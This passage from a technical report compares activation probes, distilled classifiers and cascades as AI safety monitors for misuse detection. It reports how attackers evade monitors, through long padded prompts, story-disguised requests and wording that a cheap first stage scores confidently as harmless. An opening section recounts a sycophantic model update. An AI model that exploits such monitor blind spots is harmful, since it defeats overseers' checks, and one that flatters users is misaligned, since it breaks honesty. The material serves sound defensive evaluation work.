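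Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. The combined model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. That comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable metrics and released it.

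The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had changed a mixture of rewards rather than replacing one reward model with a cheaper copy. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behavioural concerns even when user comparisons look good.

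## What is lost when an activation probe takes over from a language-model monitor?

An activation probe takes the internal activations of the model it monitors as input, whereas a distilled or quantized guard model reads the same text as the original. Replacing a language-model monitor with a probe therefore changes the monitor's input as well as its cost. At Google DeepMind, a probe that did almost as well as a language model on short attacks missed nearly nine in ten long ones.

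### From token scores to one verdict

A linear probe scores each token by taking a weighted sum of the activations at that token. Those activations also reflect earlier tokens, so the score takes some account of context.

The probe must then combine thousands of token scores into one, a step called pooling. The simplest method is to take the mean. A moving average instead follows the text from start to finish. At each token it averages the new score with its own previous value, and the highest value it reaches becomes the score for the text. An attention probe takes a weighted mean,

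Σ exp(q·xₜ)sₜ / Σ exp(q·xₜ),

where xₜ is the activations at token t, sₜ is the token's score, and q is a second set of learned weights that determines how much each token counts. Other probes use the highest mean over any ten tokens in a row, or the highest score of any single token.

An invented example shows how much the pooling method matters. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, every other token scores −2, and the probe flags any text with a pooled score above 0. The attention probe gives a token that scores 5 about 148 times the weight of one that scores −2.

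| Pooling | Request in 50 tokens | Request in 1,000 tokens | Request in 900,000 tokens | 900,000 harmless tokens, one scoring 5 by mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.8 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 4.9 | 3.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Highest moving average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest mean of ten tokens | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −1.3 |
| Highest single token | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

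Averaging the probe's scores over all tokens works for a short text, but in a longer one the harmless tokens dilute the harmful request's effect on the average. Attention weighting has the same problem once the text is long enough, because 900,000 ordinary tokens outweigh even 20 heavily weighted ones. Methods based on a maximum avoid this dilution, but a stray high-scoring token can trigger them, and long texts contain more stray tokens. Averaging over ten tokens at a time before taking the maximum somewhat reduces these false alarms, provided that real requests keep a high score for about ten tokens.

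Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, because the model has already computed the activations that the probe uses. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

These figures understate the effect on a real service, because users have to wait for the probe's scores. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a probe on Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared Beam's graphics processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the output loss to 0.6%.

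An operator can give a prompted language model a new policy by rewriting its instructions, but a probe must be retrained on new labelled examples. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and the operator needs access to those activations.

### How large a classifier can a probe match?

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with language-model classifiers of several sizes. They trained all the probes and classifiers on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Half of the prompts sought information about biological weapons, and the team had rewritten some of these as jailbreaks, translated them into other languages or encoded them in ciphers.

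About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were disguised questions about dangerous biology, and some of the disguises were absent from the classifiers' training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had obtained a harmful answer while trying to break an earlier set of classifiers. Many of the harmless test prompts only sounded dangerous, so false positive rates were probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

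The moving-average probe scored between two classifiers on the logarithmic AUROC described earlier, one that needs 2% of the watched model's computation and one that needs 9%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which needs 0.6%. A third probe also scored between the 2% and 9% classifiers. It appends a question to the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses only the activations at the end of that question. Processing the question adds about 3% to the watched model's computation.

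These are good results for probes that add almost no compute, but a developer would usually be replacing a larger classifier. Anthropic's Haiku-based filter had an overhead of about 25%, and the probes scored below even the classifier with a 9% overhead. A less drastic replacement, a retrained copy of only the watched model's last layer, performed about as well as a separate classifier with a 25% overhead. The researchers put the copy's overhead at roughly 4%, though that figure is only illustrative because the real one is confidential.

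Loss on data resembling the training set didn't predict these results. Classifiers with only a few retrained layers had a much higher loss than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance, so a developer who chose by loss would have rejected them. This mismatch concerns the partly retrained classifiers, not the linear probes, but it is still a reason to compare any replacement with its original on unfamiliar data too. A replacement could presumably also have a low loss on familiar data and perform poorly elsewhere.

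The study includes no adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about a detector and tries to get past it. The 2,500 prompts came from attacks on other models guarded by other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that probes could be weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model the attacker is manipulating. They also think distillation or more training data might make the small classifiers more competitive.

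### A stronger probe that flags more science

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a better way to train a probe. People testing Anthropic's earlier classifiers got past them by splitting up harmful requests or disguising the answers. The new classifiers therefore judge each answer together with the request, while the model is still writing. Learning to judge an unfinished answer is difficult when the labels cover only the whole exchange. If an answer turns harmful near the end, ordinary training pushes the probe to score the harmless beginning as harmful too.

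Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray token couldn't flag an exchange. They also weighted each position in the training loss in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score there. Positions with high scores then dominate the loss, and the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best. Using activations from all of the model's layers also helped, bringing that share down to about 1.4%.

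The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with weapons. The probe let through fewer attacks than a language-model classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and slightly more than one based on Haiku 4.5. These classifiers had been trained for the task, so this was a harder comparison than one with a general-purpose model.

The probe did, however, flag harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. All of them had the same refusal rate on the general traffic in WildChat, so matching false positive rates there didn't reveal this difference. The researchers also used recorded attacks and cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how the probe would handle very long texts.

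The probe also made different errors. On attempted attacks, the two language-model classifiers ranked exchanges more similarly than the probe and the Haiku-based classifier did. A developer who replaces a language model with a probe should therefore expect the two to disagree on more cases than two language models would, even if their error totals are similar. Anthropic makes use of these differences by running the probe on every exchange and a language-model classifier on those the probe flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and a model-based reviewer as the next.

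### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues hoped to replace prompted Gemini models with activation probes that detect when someone asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on long prompts made by surrounding a request with computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

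The table gives error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor and for four probes. "Disguised attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The selected probe is the one Kramár and colleagues chose for further study.

| Test group | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Linear, mean | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Selected probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed: short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 9.98% | 9.40% | 8.58% |
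| Missed: long attacks | 6.06% | 99.13% | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.03% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 13.51% | 63.32% | 35.91% | 29.34% | 26.25% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 70.48% | 2.40% | 3.33% | 2.41% |
| Missed: disguised attacks | 20.65% | 47.56% | 43.39% | 35.50% | 42.46% |
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
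| False alarms: short security questions | 14.09% | 11.41% | 10.07% | 7.04% | 6.71% |
| False alarms: security conversations | 19.67% | 8.20% | 3.28% | 4.92% | 11.48% |

The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks, while Flash missed 6.06%. On short prompts alone, the probe looks like a reasonable replacement, because it missed only 1.4 percentage points more of the attacks than Flash and raised the same share of false alarms on ordinary prompts. Long attacks may be rare in a service's logs, but attackers choose the length of their prompts and might send more long ones if they discovered the weakness.

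The failure comes mainly from pooling. A linear probe trained the same way as the mean probe, but scored by its highest moving average, missed 1.73% of long attacks, compared with 99.13% for the mean probe. But it flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues made a similar change to an attention probe, replacing the weighted mean with the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of learned weights. That probe missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts.

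One repair is to train on long prompts, which cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed to 1.34%. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory.

The other fix is a better pooling method. The selected probe takes an attention-weighted mean over each ten-token window and uses the highest one. Although it was trained only on shorter prompts, it missed 3.03% of long attacks, half as many as Flash did.

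Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After trying about 2,500 designs, it found a probe that also uses maxima and performs about as well as the selected one. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points for each design helped much less than choosing a better design.

The selected probe still misses about twice as many attacks as Flash in two groups, those spread over several turns (26.25% against 13.51%) and those disguised as stories (42.46% against 20.65%). A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the probe already raises more false alarms than Flash on short and long ordinary prompts. The training data included attacks over several turns, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the gap on those attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each disguised attack in a single attempt,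 without targeting the probe or learning whether it had flagged the attack, so a determined attacker might evade the probe more often.

However, the probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than the language-model monitor and flagged fewer harmless questions about security. The percentages for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that group probably contains only 61 conversations, and the difference is five false alarms.

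The selected probe and Flash have the same miss rate on short attacks, but the study doesn't report whether they missed the same attacks.

Kramár and colleagues combine these rates into one weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) had lower errors than every probe, although the paper says that one of its probes outperforms all the language models. The best probe, trained on long prompts, scored 2.38%, and the selected probe scored 2.64%. The uncertainty is large enough that the order could differ in another test.

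### Does the Iris Cyber Probe beat a text monitor?

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues presented in November 2026, seems to reverse the usual result. It monitors Beam while the model carries out long tasks with tools. The probe updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token instead of pooling the scores at the end, so each score can reflect earlier messages.

Alfano and colleagues split more than 50,000 conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. They compared it with three language models that read each chunk along with the conversation before it and rated the chunk's harmfulness from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the probe and one of these text monitors, Kimi K3, at two settings. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% or 1% of harmless conversations in a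 separate validation set.

| Measure | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% | 1.59% | 0.85% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

At the 5% setting, the probe leads by 20 points on chunks but only 1.5 points on whole conversations. A harmful conversation contains nearly nine harmful chunks on average, and one flag is enough to catch it. The 20-point lead matters to an operator who wants to block each harmful step and let the rest continue, but the two monitors are almost equal for one who stops the conversation at the first flag. At the 1% setting, the probe has a clear lead on conversations too, though the best text monitor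 there was GLM-5.3 Flash, with 73.3%.

Alfano and colleagues' labelling method favours the probe. A language-model judge labelled both the training and test chunks, using several calls per chunk to work through a series of policy questions. The probe was trained on about a million examples labelled this way. The text monitors were not trained for the task and had only a description of the policy and a single call per chunk. Part of the probe's lead may therefore be agreement with the judge, including on any mistakes the judge makes consistently.

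The test also leaves out chunks on which the judge's answers led to conflicting verdicts. Those are probably the hardest cases, and the test doesn't show which monitor would handle them better. The training and test conversations also came from the same sources. Conversations from real use were harder than synthetic ones. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the researchers' synthetic campaign but only 72.7% of those from real use.

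Some of the probe's apparent false positives may be the judge's mistakes. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed. Alternatively, the probe's memory may keep its scores high after a harmful request, even when the next step is harmless. Human labels for the chunks on which the probe and Kimi K3 disagree would help separate the two explanations.

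Tests on other data were less favourable to the probe. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests about cybersecurity, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones at the 5% setting. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.93%. All three text monitors did better than the probe over the whole range of false positive rates up to 10%. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions here, with a separate threshold.

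Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that an outside company's automated attacker had made on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour still had at least one unflagged success. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this wasn't an adaptive test either.

A fairer comparison would train a text monitor on the same million chunks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closer to this because its probe and classifiers were trained on largely the same data, and its probe performed slightly worse than the Haiku-based classifier. The Iris results show that a specialized probe can outperform a general-purpose language model at locating harm in long tasks, but a developer whose current monitor is already trained for the job shouldn't expect the same gain.

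### When the watched model changes

A probe may stop working when the developer updates the model it monitors, because the update can change the model's activations even if its answers stay much the same. A text monitor can usually keep working after such an update.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated such changes by training simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the activations of two Qwen models, then adding random noise to the activations. With noise of size 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8. This happens because the noise often pushes a score to the wrong side of the threshold without reducing its magnitude. An operator who watched only the average confidence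 could easily miss the failure.

The experiment added noise to activations instead of updating a model, so it doesn't show that real updates cause such a collapse. Real updates may change activations differently, as an appendix notes. The noise also seems to have been much larger than the paper suggests. The paper says that noise of size 0.02 turns the activations by about 1°. But by its formula for random noise, each of the 896 numbers in an activation changes by about 0.02, so the total change has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Since the original activations have a length of 1, this turns them by about 31°.

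*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on real model updates. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, then altered the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. The study used six layers and five training samples for each probe, which gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

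Quantizing the watched model caused a large drop in only 0.8% to 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method, while fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43% to 54%. After fine-tuning, 13.75% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable, whereas no probe fell that low after quantization. The damage was worst when the developer fine-tuned a model that was already quantized. The 2,520 comparisons cover only 84 combinations of model, task and update, so the exact percentages are less certain than the total suggests, but the difference between fine-tuning and quantization is too large for that to explain.

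The task mattered nearly as much as the update. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. AUROC also understated the loss at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median loss was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a false positive rate of 1%. The recall figure is rough because the test had only about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to one or two false alarms.

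*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms the contrast between the two kinds of update. On Qwen2.5-7B, quantization changed the average AUROC by less than half a point, while fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests did much more damage. This damage appeared on XSTest, the same prompts Duan used for the most stable of the four tasks, so a probe that survives one round of fine-tuning may fail after another. To reduce the damage, the paper proposes describing each input by how closely its activations resemble those of a fixed set of reference texts. On a smaller Qwen model, this kept the average loss below 5 points in every setting.

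Fine-tuning seems to move the information that a probe relies on without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A repair that needs no labels worked nearly as well. The developer runs the old and new models on the same texts, fits a transformation that approximates the old activations from the new ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In a separate set of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, since a probe had only to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. But the probes for personal information, whose performance had fallen most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

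Duan's results come from two fairly small models and from linear probes that use only the last token of a prompt, so they may not apply to the pooled probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The tests also included no attackers. Until someone repeats the work with pooled probes, a developer who adopts one has to retest it, at the threshold in use, every time the monitored model is fine-tuned.

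## Does keeping the old component for uncertain cases remove the risk?

A developer who adopts a cheaper component can keep the original in a cascade that sends it the cases where the replacement is uncertain. This protects against the replacement's mistakes only on inputs that reach the original, so a harmful exchange that the replacement confidently classifies as harmless gets no second check.

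### Two thresholds and what they cost

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds on the cheap component's score. The system passes an input that scores at or below the first threshold and flags one that scores at or above the second. It sends anything in between to the expensive component, whose decision is final.

Suppose the replacement costs c₁ per input, the original costs c₂, and a share f of inputs falls between the thresholds. Then

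expected cost per input = c₁ + f·c₂.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula with f measured only on harmless inputs, because harmful ones are too rare to affect total compute. If the replacement uses 1% as much compute as the original and sends on 8% of inputs (f = 0.08), the cascade uses 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09 of the original's compute, an elevenfold saving. Most of that 0.09 comes from f, so an operator who wants to save more has to narrow the band between the thresholds.

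For recall, let h be the share of harmful cases that the replacement flags outright, m the share that it sends on, and r the original's recall on those. Then

recall = h + m·r.

Recall can't exceed h + m, however good the original is. The table applies this to the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, in which the original alone catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and the replacement alone catches 45.

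| Replacement's score | Exchanges | Harmful | Original would catch | Cascade catches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the second threshold | 5,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Between the thresholds | 800,000 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Below the first threshold | 9,195,000 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 65 |

The cascade's recall is 65%, which is 20 points higher than the replacement's alone and 25 points lower than the original's. Even a perfect component in place of the original would raise recall only to 70%. Lowering the first threshold would help if the 30 passed exchanges scored just below it. If they scored near zero, the threshold would have to fall so far that most harmless traffic would go to the original too.

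Compared with running the original on everything,

change in recall = G − L,

where G is the share of harmful cases that the replacement flags outright and the original would miss, and L is the share that the replacement passes outright and the original would catch. In the table, G is 0 and L is 25%. A cascade can therefore have higher recall than the original, but only if the replacement confidently catches harm that the original misses.

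### Cascades that did as well as the original

Cascades have often performed well in tests so far. Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Flash about 8% of inputs. The combination had a lower measured error than either component alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input. Sending Flash 8% of inputs would cost about a twelfth as much if they were of average length, so either those inputs were shorter than average or the share was smaller. An appendix gives the share as about 3%.

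Their method for choosing the thresholds starts by sending every input to the language model. It then moves inputs to the probe in steps, each time from whichever end of the score range adds less error per call saved. The error falls at first, because the probe is right about some inputs with extreme scores that the language model gets wrong.

The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade might not lead in another test. The error measure gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses, so a cascade can score better than Flash without catching more attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that the cascade also has a lower miss rate than the language model, but the graph they cite shows only the combined error.

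Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades with a single threshold. The first stage accepts everything that scores below the threshold, and a classifier as large as the monitored model judges the rest. With either the moving-average probe or the retrained last layer as the first stage, the compute required fell more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades performed slightly better than the large classifier alone.

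The researchers attribute the gain to the two stages making partly independent errors. Suppose the large classifier alone catches 90 harmful exchanges and raises 10,000 false alarms. If the first stage screens out 6,000 of the false alarms and only two of the harmful exchanges, the cascade catches 88 and raises 4,000 false alarms. The operator can then lower the large classifier's threshold until false alarms return to 10,000, and the cascade may well catch more than 90. If the first stage instead gave high scores to the same harmless exchanges as the large classifier, it would screen out none of them and the gain would disappear.

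Some pairs of components make more independent errors than others. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that only 23% of errors overlapped between two kinds of classifier and built a three-stage pipeline that uses both. Even with this little overlap, sending a narrower band of scores to the last stage raised the miss rate. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combines a small encoder with an 8-billion-parameter guard model in a cascade. The cascade's F1 on unsafe text was between the two models' individual scores and rose as a larger share of traffic went to the larger model.

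An attacker could do much better against a cascade than these tests suggest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the weak model to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the strong model never checks it. *False Floors* (2026), a study of systems that route risky requests away from a cheap model, shows how much a model's detection rate can depend on an attack's wording. One model flagged at least 99% of attacks written with each of three templates, 45% of those written with a fourth, and 6.7% of those written with a fifth, which was also the template that succeeded most often.

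### A guarantee, and what it covers

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a formal guarantee for cascades of language models that judge which of two responses is better. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a failure probability, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method finds thresholds for which

P(the verdict agrees with people, given that the cascade reaches a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

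The method needs a calibration set of comparisons that people have already judged. For each judge, it starts with the strictest confidence threshold, counts how many verdicts above the threshold differ from people's, and computes an exact upper bound on the disagreement rate. It then loosens the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds α. In use, if the first judge isn't confident enough about a comparison, the comparison goes to a more expensive judge. If no judge is confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict.

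One test set a target of 85% agreement, with 500 calibration comparisons and a δ of 10%. The cascade met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of the evaluations. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. But the cascade gave no verdict on 37% of comparisons. It also prompted each judge five times to estimate that judge's confidence, which made it 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once. A version with one prompt per judge cost about a third less than GPT-4 and covered nearly as many comparisons as the five-prompt version.

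The guarantee assumes that later comparisons come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the calibration set and the later comparisons contained responses from different chat models. An attacker who searches for the first judge's mistakes would change the distribution much more than that.

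For a safety component, the main difficulty is that the guarantee covers only average agreement. In the table above, the replacement is correct on 99.9997% of the exchanges it passes outright, but those exchanges contain 30% of the harm. A safety cascade also can't withhold a verdict, because someone has to decide whether the exchange goes ahead.

A developer could apply the same procedure to harmful cases alone, setting the first threshold so that an upper bound on the share of harmful cases scoring below it stays within a chosen limit. By the earlier calculation, 300 known harmful cases with none below the threshold would be enough for a 1% limit, but only for attacks that resemble those 300.

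### When the cascade measures itself

How often the original overrules the replacement may be a misleading way to judge the replacement. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) shows how misleading a cascade's own figures can be. In the paper's cascade, a small student model answers mathematics questions and a verifier model reads each answer without seeing the solution. Answers that the verifier accepts go to the user, and a stronger model's answers replace the rest. The researchers had the solutions, so they could count the wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

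With a 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate varied because the researchers repeatedly retrained the student on questions it had failed, which made the student worse. Without this retraining, the true rate stayed near 13%.

The share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose from 12% for a student with half a billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, then levelled off. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger students making subtler mistakes. Stronger students also make fewer mistakes, so the number of wrong answers accepted needn't rise as fast as the share. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut the share from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong,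 and much of the saving was lost.

All of these tasks are mathematics. Each training run used a single random seed, so the path from 14% to 32% could look different in another run. The comparison of student sizes involved no training, so it doesn't have that problem. A safety cascade is worse off than this one in one respect, because its original model doesn't check anything the replacement passes outright, while the verifier here checked every answer.

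Retraining the replacement on the original's decisions has a related weakness. The original judges only inputs between the thresholds, so the training data contain no corrections for confident misses. Rajput and colleagues simulated a loop of this kind, in which the student's true error fell from 33% to 25% and went no lower, while the verifier's estimate was under 5%. They had given the simulated verifier a fixed region in which it accepted everything, so some remaining error was almost inevitable. The amount that remained shows that learning from visible mistakes corrected only some of the hidden ones.

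### When both components make the same mistakes

A cascade also gains little if the original would have made the same mistakes as the replacement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which work in the same way. Jev is the judge whose confident misses other guard models often shared. All five models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded.

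The three language models gave 252 verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Shared errors were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which a cascade keeps. No cascade with these language models as its second stage beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen to suit the test data.

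Some of the shared "errors" may be matters of opinion. Where several people had graded the same text, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Most of the tasks were also unrelated to safety.

If both components make the same mistakes, G and L are both small. The cascade then performs little worse than the original, but the original can't correct the replacement's mistakes.

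*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cascade on a task closer to monitoring, deciding whether a document supports a claim. Jev answered first, and GPT-6 Astra handled the roughly 30% of claims on which Jev was less confident. The table gives results on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims.

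| System | Unsupported claims passed | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev alone | 23.2% | 73.3% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 19.2% | 74.1% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 14.1% | 73.8% | $8.93 |

The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and was 0.83 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from −3.36 to 4.86. Accuracy understates the benefit, because the cascade closed 44% of the gap between Jev and Astra in the number of unsupported claims passed, at a third of Astra's price. That improvement over Jev is of borderline statistical significance. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

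In the same study, sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random gave results that the test couldn't distinguish from Astra's own, so using Jev's confidence to choose claims may have contributed little. When the researchers chose the threshold on the same claims they used for scoring, accuracy was 1.72 points higher than with separate data, about twice the cascade's gain over Jev. Kramár and colleagues also chose their best setting from test results, though they consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity. The company that employs do Rosario and Atef sells claim verification, and the two have released their predictions and code.

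### What to audit below the first threshold

Below the first threshold, an operator relies on the replacement alone to judge an exchange harmless. The operator can check those judgments by running the original on a random sample of these exchanges. In the example, auditing 5% of them adds about 460,000 runs and raises the cascade's compute from 0.09 to about 0.14 of the original's, which is still a sevenfold saving.

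Each of the 25 exchanges that the original would have caught then has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The sample from one batch of 10 million exchanges has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and the samples from ten batches should include 12 or 13, enough for a rough estimate of the total loss. Reviewers need to label only the sampled exchanges that the original flags. The sample has to include exchanges with the very lowest scores, because the confident misses are among them.

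Random audits don't help attackers, because they only add checks. Resending a request makes detection more likely. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues advise against choosing at random between two cascade settings, since an attacker could resend a request until the more lenient one came up.

Five harmful exchanges below the threshold would pass the original too, so checking with the original can't reveal them. Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly labelling a small sample with a source outside the cascade. That works when 14% of answers are wrong, because 100 labels would make the problem obvious. But harmful exchanges are usually too rare for a random sample to find them, as the earlier calculations showed.

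Operators therefore also need to send known harmful requests, including new attacks written against the replacement, through the whole cascade and count how many score below the first threshold. People should choose and label these requests, rather than the original component.

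## How should a replacement be released, and what has gone wrong in practice?

A replacement that passes its tests can still fail once it runs on an operator's own servers and real users respond to it. Software companies often release risky changes in stages to find faults while few people depend on the new version. The table applies that approach to a safety component.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
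|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the original and its threshold | Later changes in either component | Mistakes the original already makes |
| 2. Fix a margin for each group of cases | Nothing by itself, but it prevents a choice of margin to suit the results | Harm outside the chosen groups |
| 3. Run the offline and disagreement tests | Lost catches of known kinds | New kinds of attack, faults in the live servers |
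| 4. Run the replacement in shadow | Disagreements on real traffic, slow or missing verdicts | Shared misses, attackers' response to the replacement |
| 5. Release it to a small share of traffic | More false alarms, faulty blocking, complaints | A fall in recall, because the share contains too little harm |
| 6. Keep the original on a random sample | Lost catches after full release | Shared misses, very rare losses |
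| 7. Define what triggers a return | Nothing new, but it settles in advance what the other findings will lead to | Problems that no trigger covers |

### Freezing a component that someone else owns

To freeze the original, the developer keeps everything that affects its decisions: the weights, the threshold, any written instructions, the code that shortens or formats the input, and the software that runs the original. For an activation probe, this includes the version of the monitored model that the probe was trained on. The developer also saves the original's score on every test case. Otherwise, a difference that appears later could come from either the original or the replacement.

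Customers can't freeze a component that a vendor runs. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has rated the toxicity of online comments since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without providing a changelog or letting users stay on an older version.

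Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these updates in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they used Perspective to rescore about 99,000 prompts that it had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above a threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 prompts newly rose above it. The old and new verdicts agreed on about 89% of prompts, but an operator who kept the same threshold would have lost nearly half of the flags on this text. Some of the lost flags were probably mistakes, since Jigsaw retrained the model partly to correct its biases, but the scores alone can't show how many.

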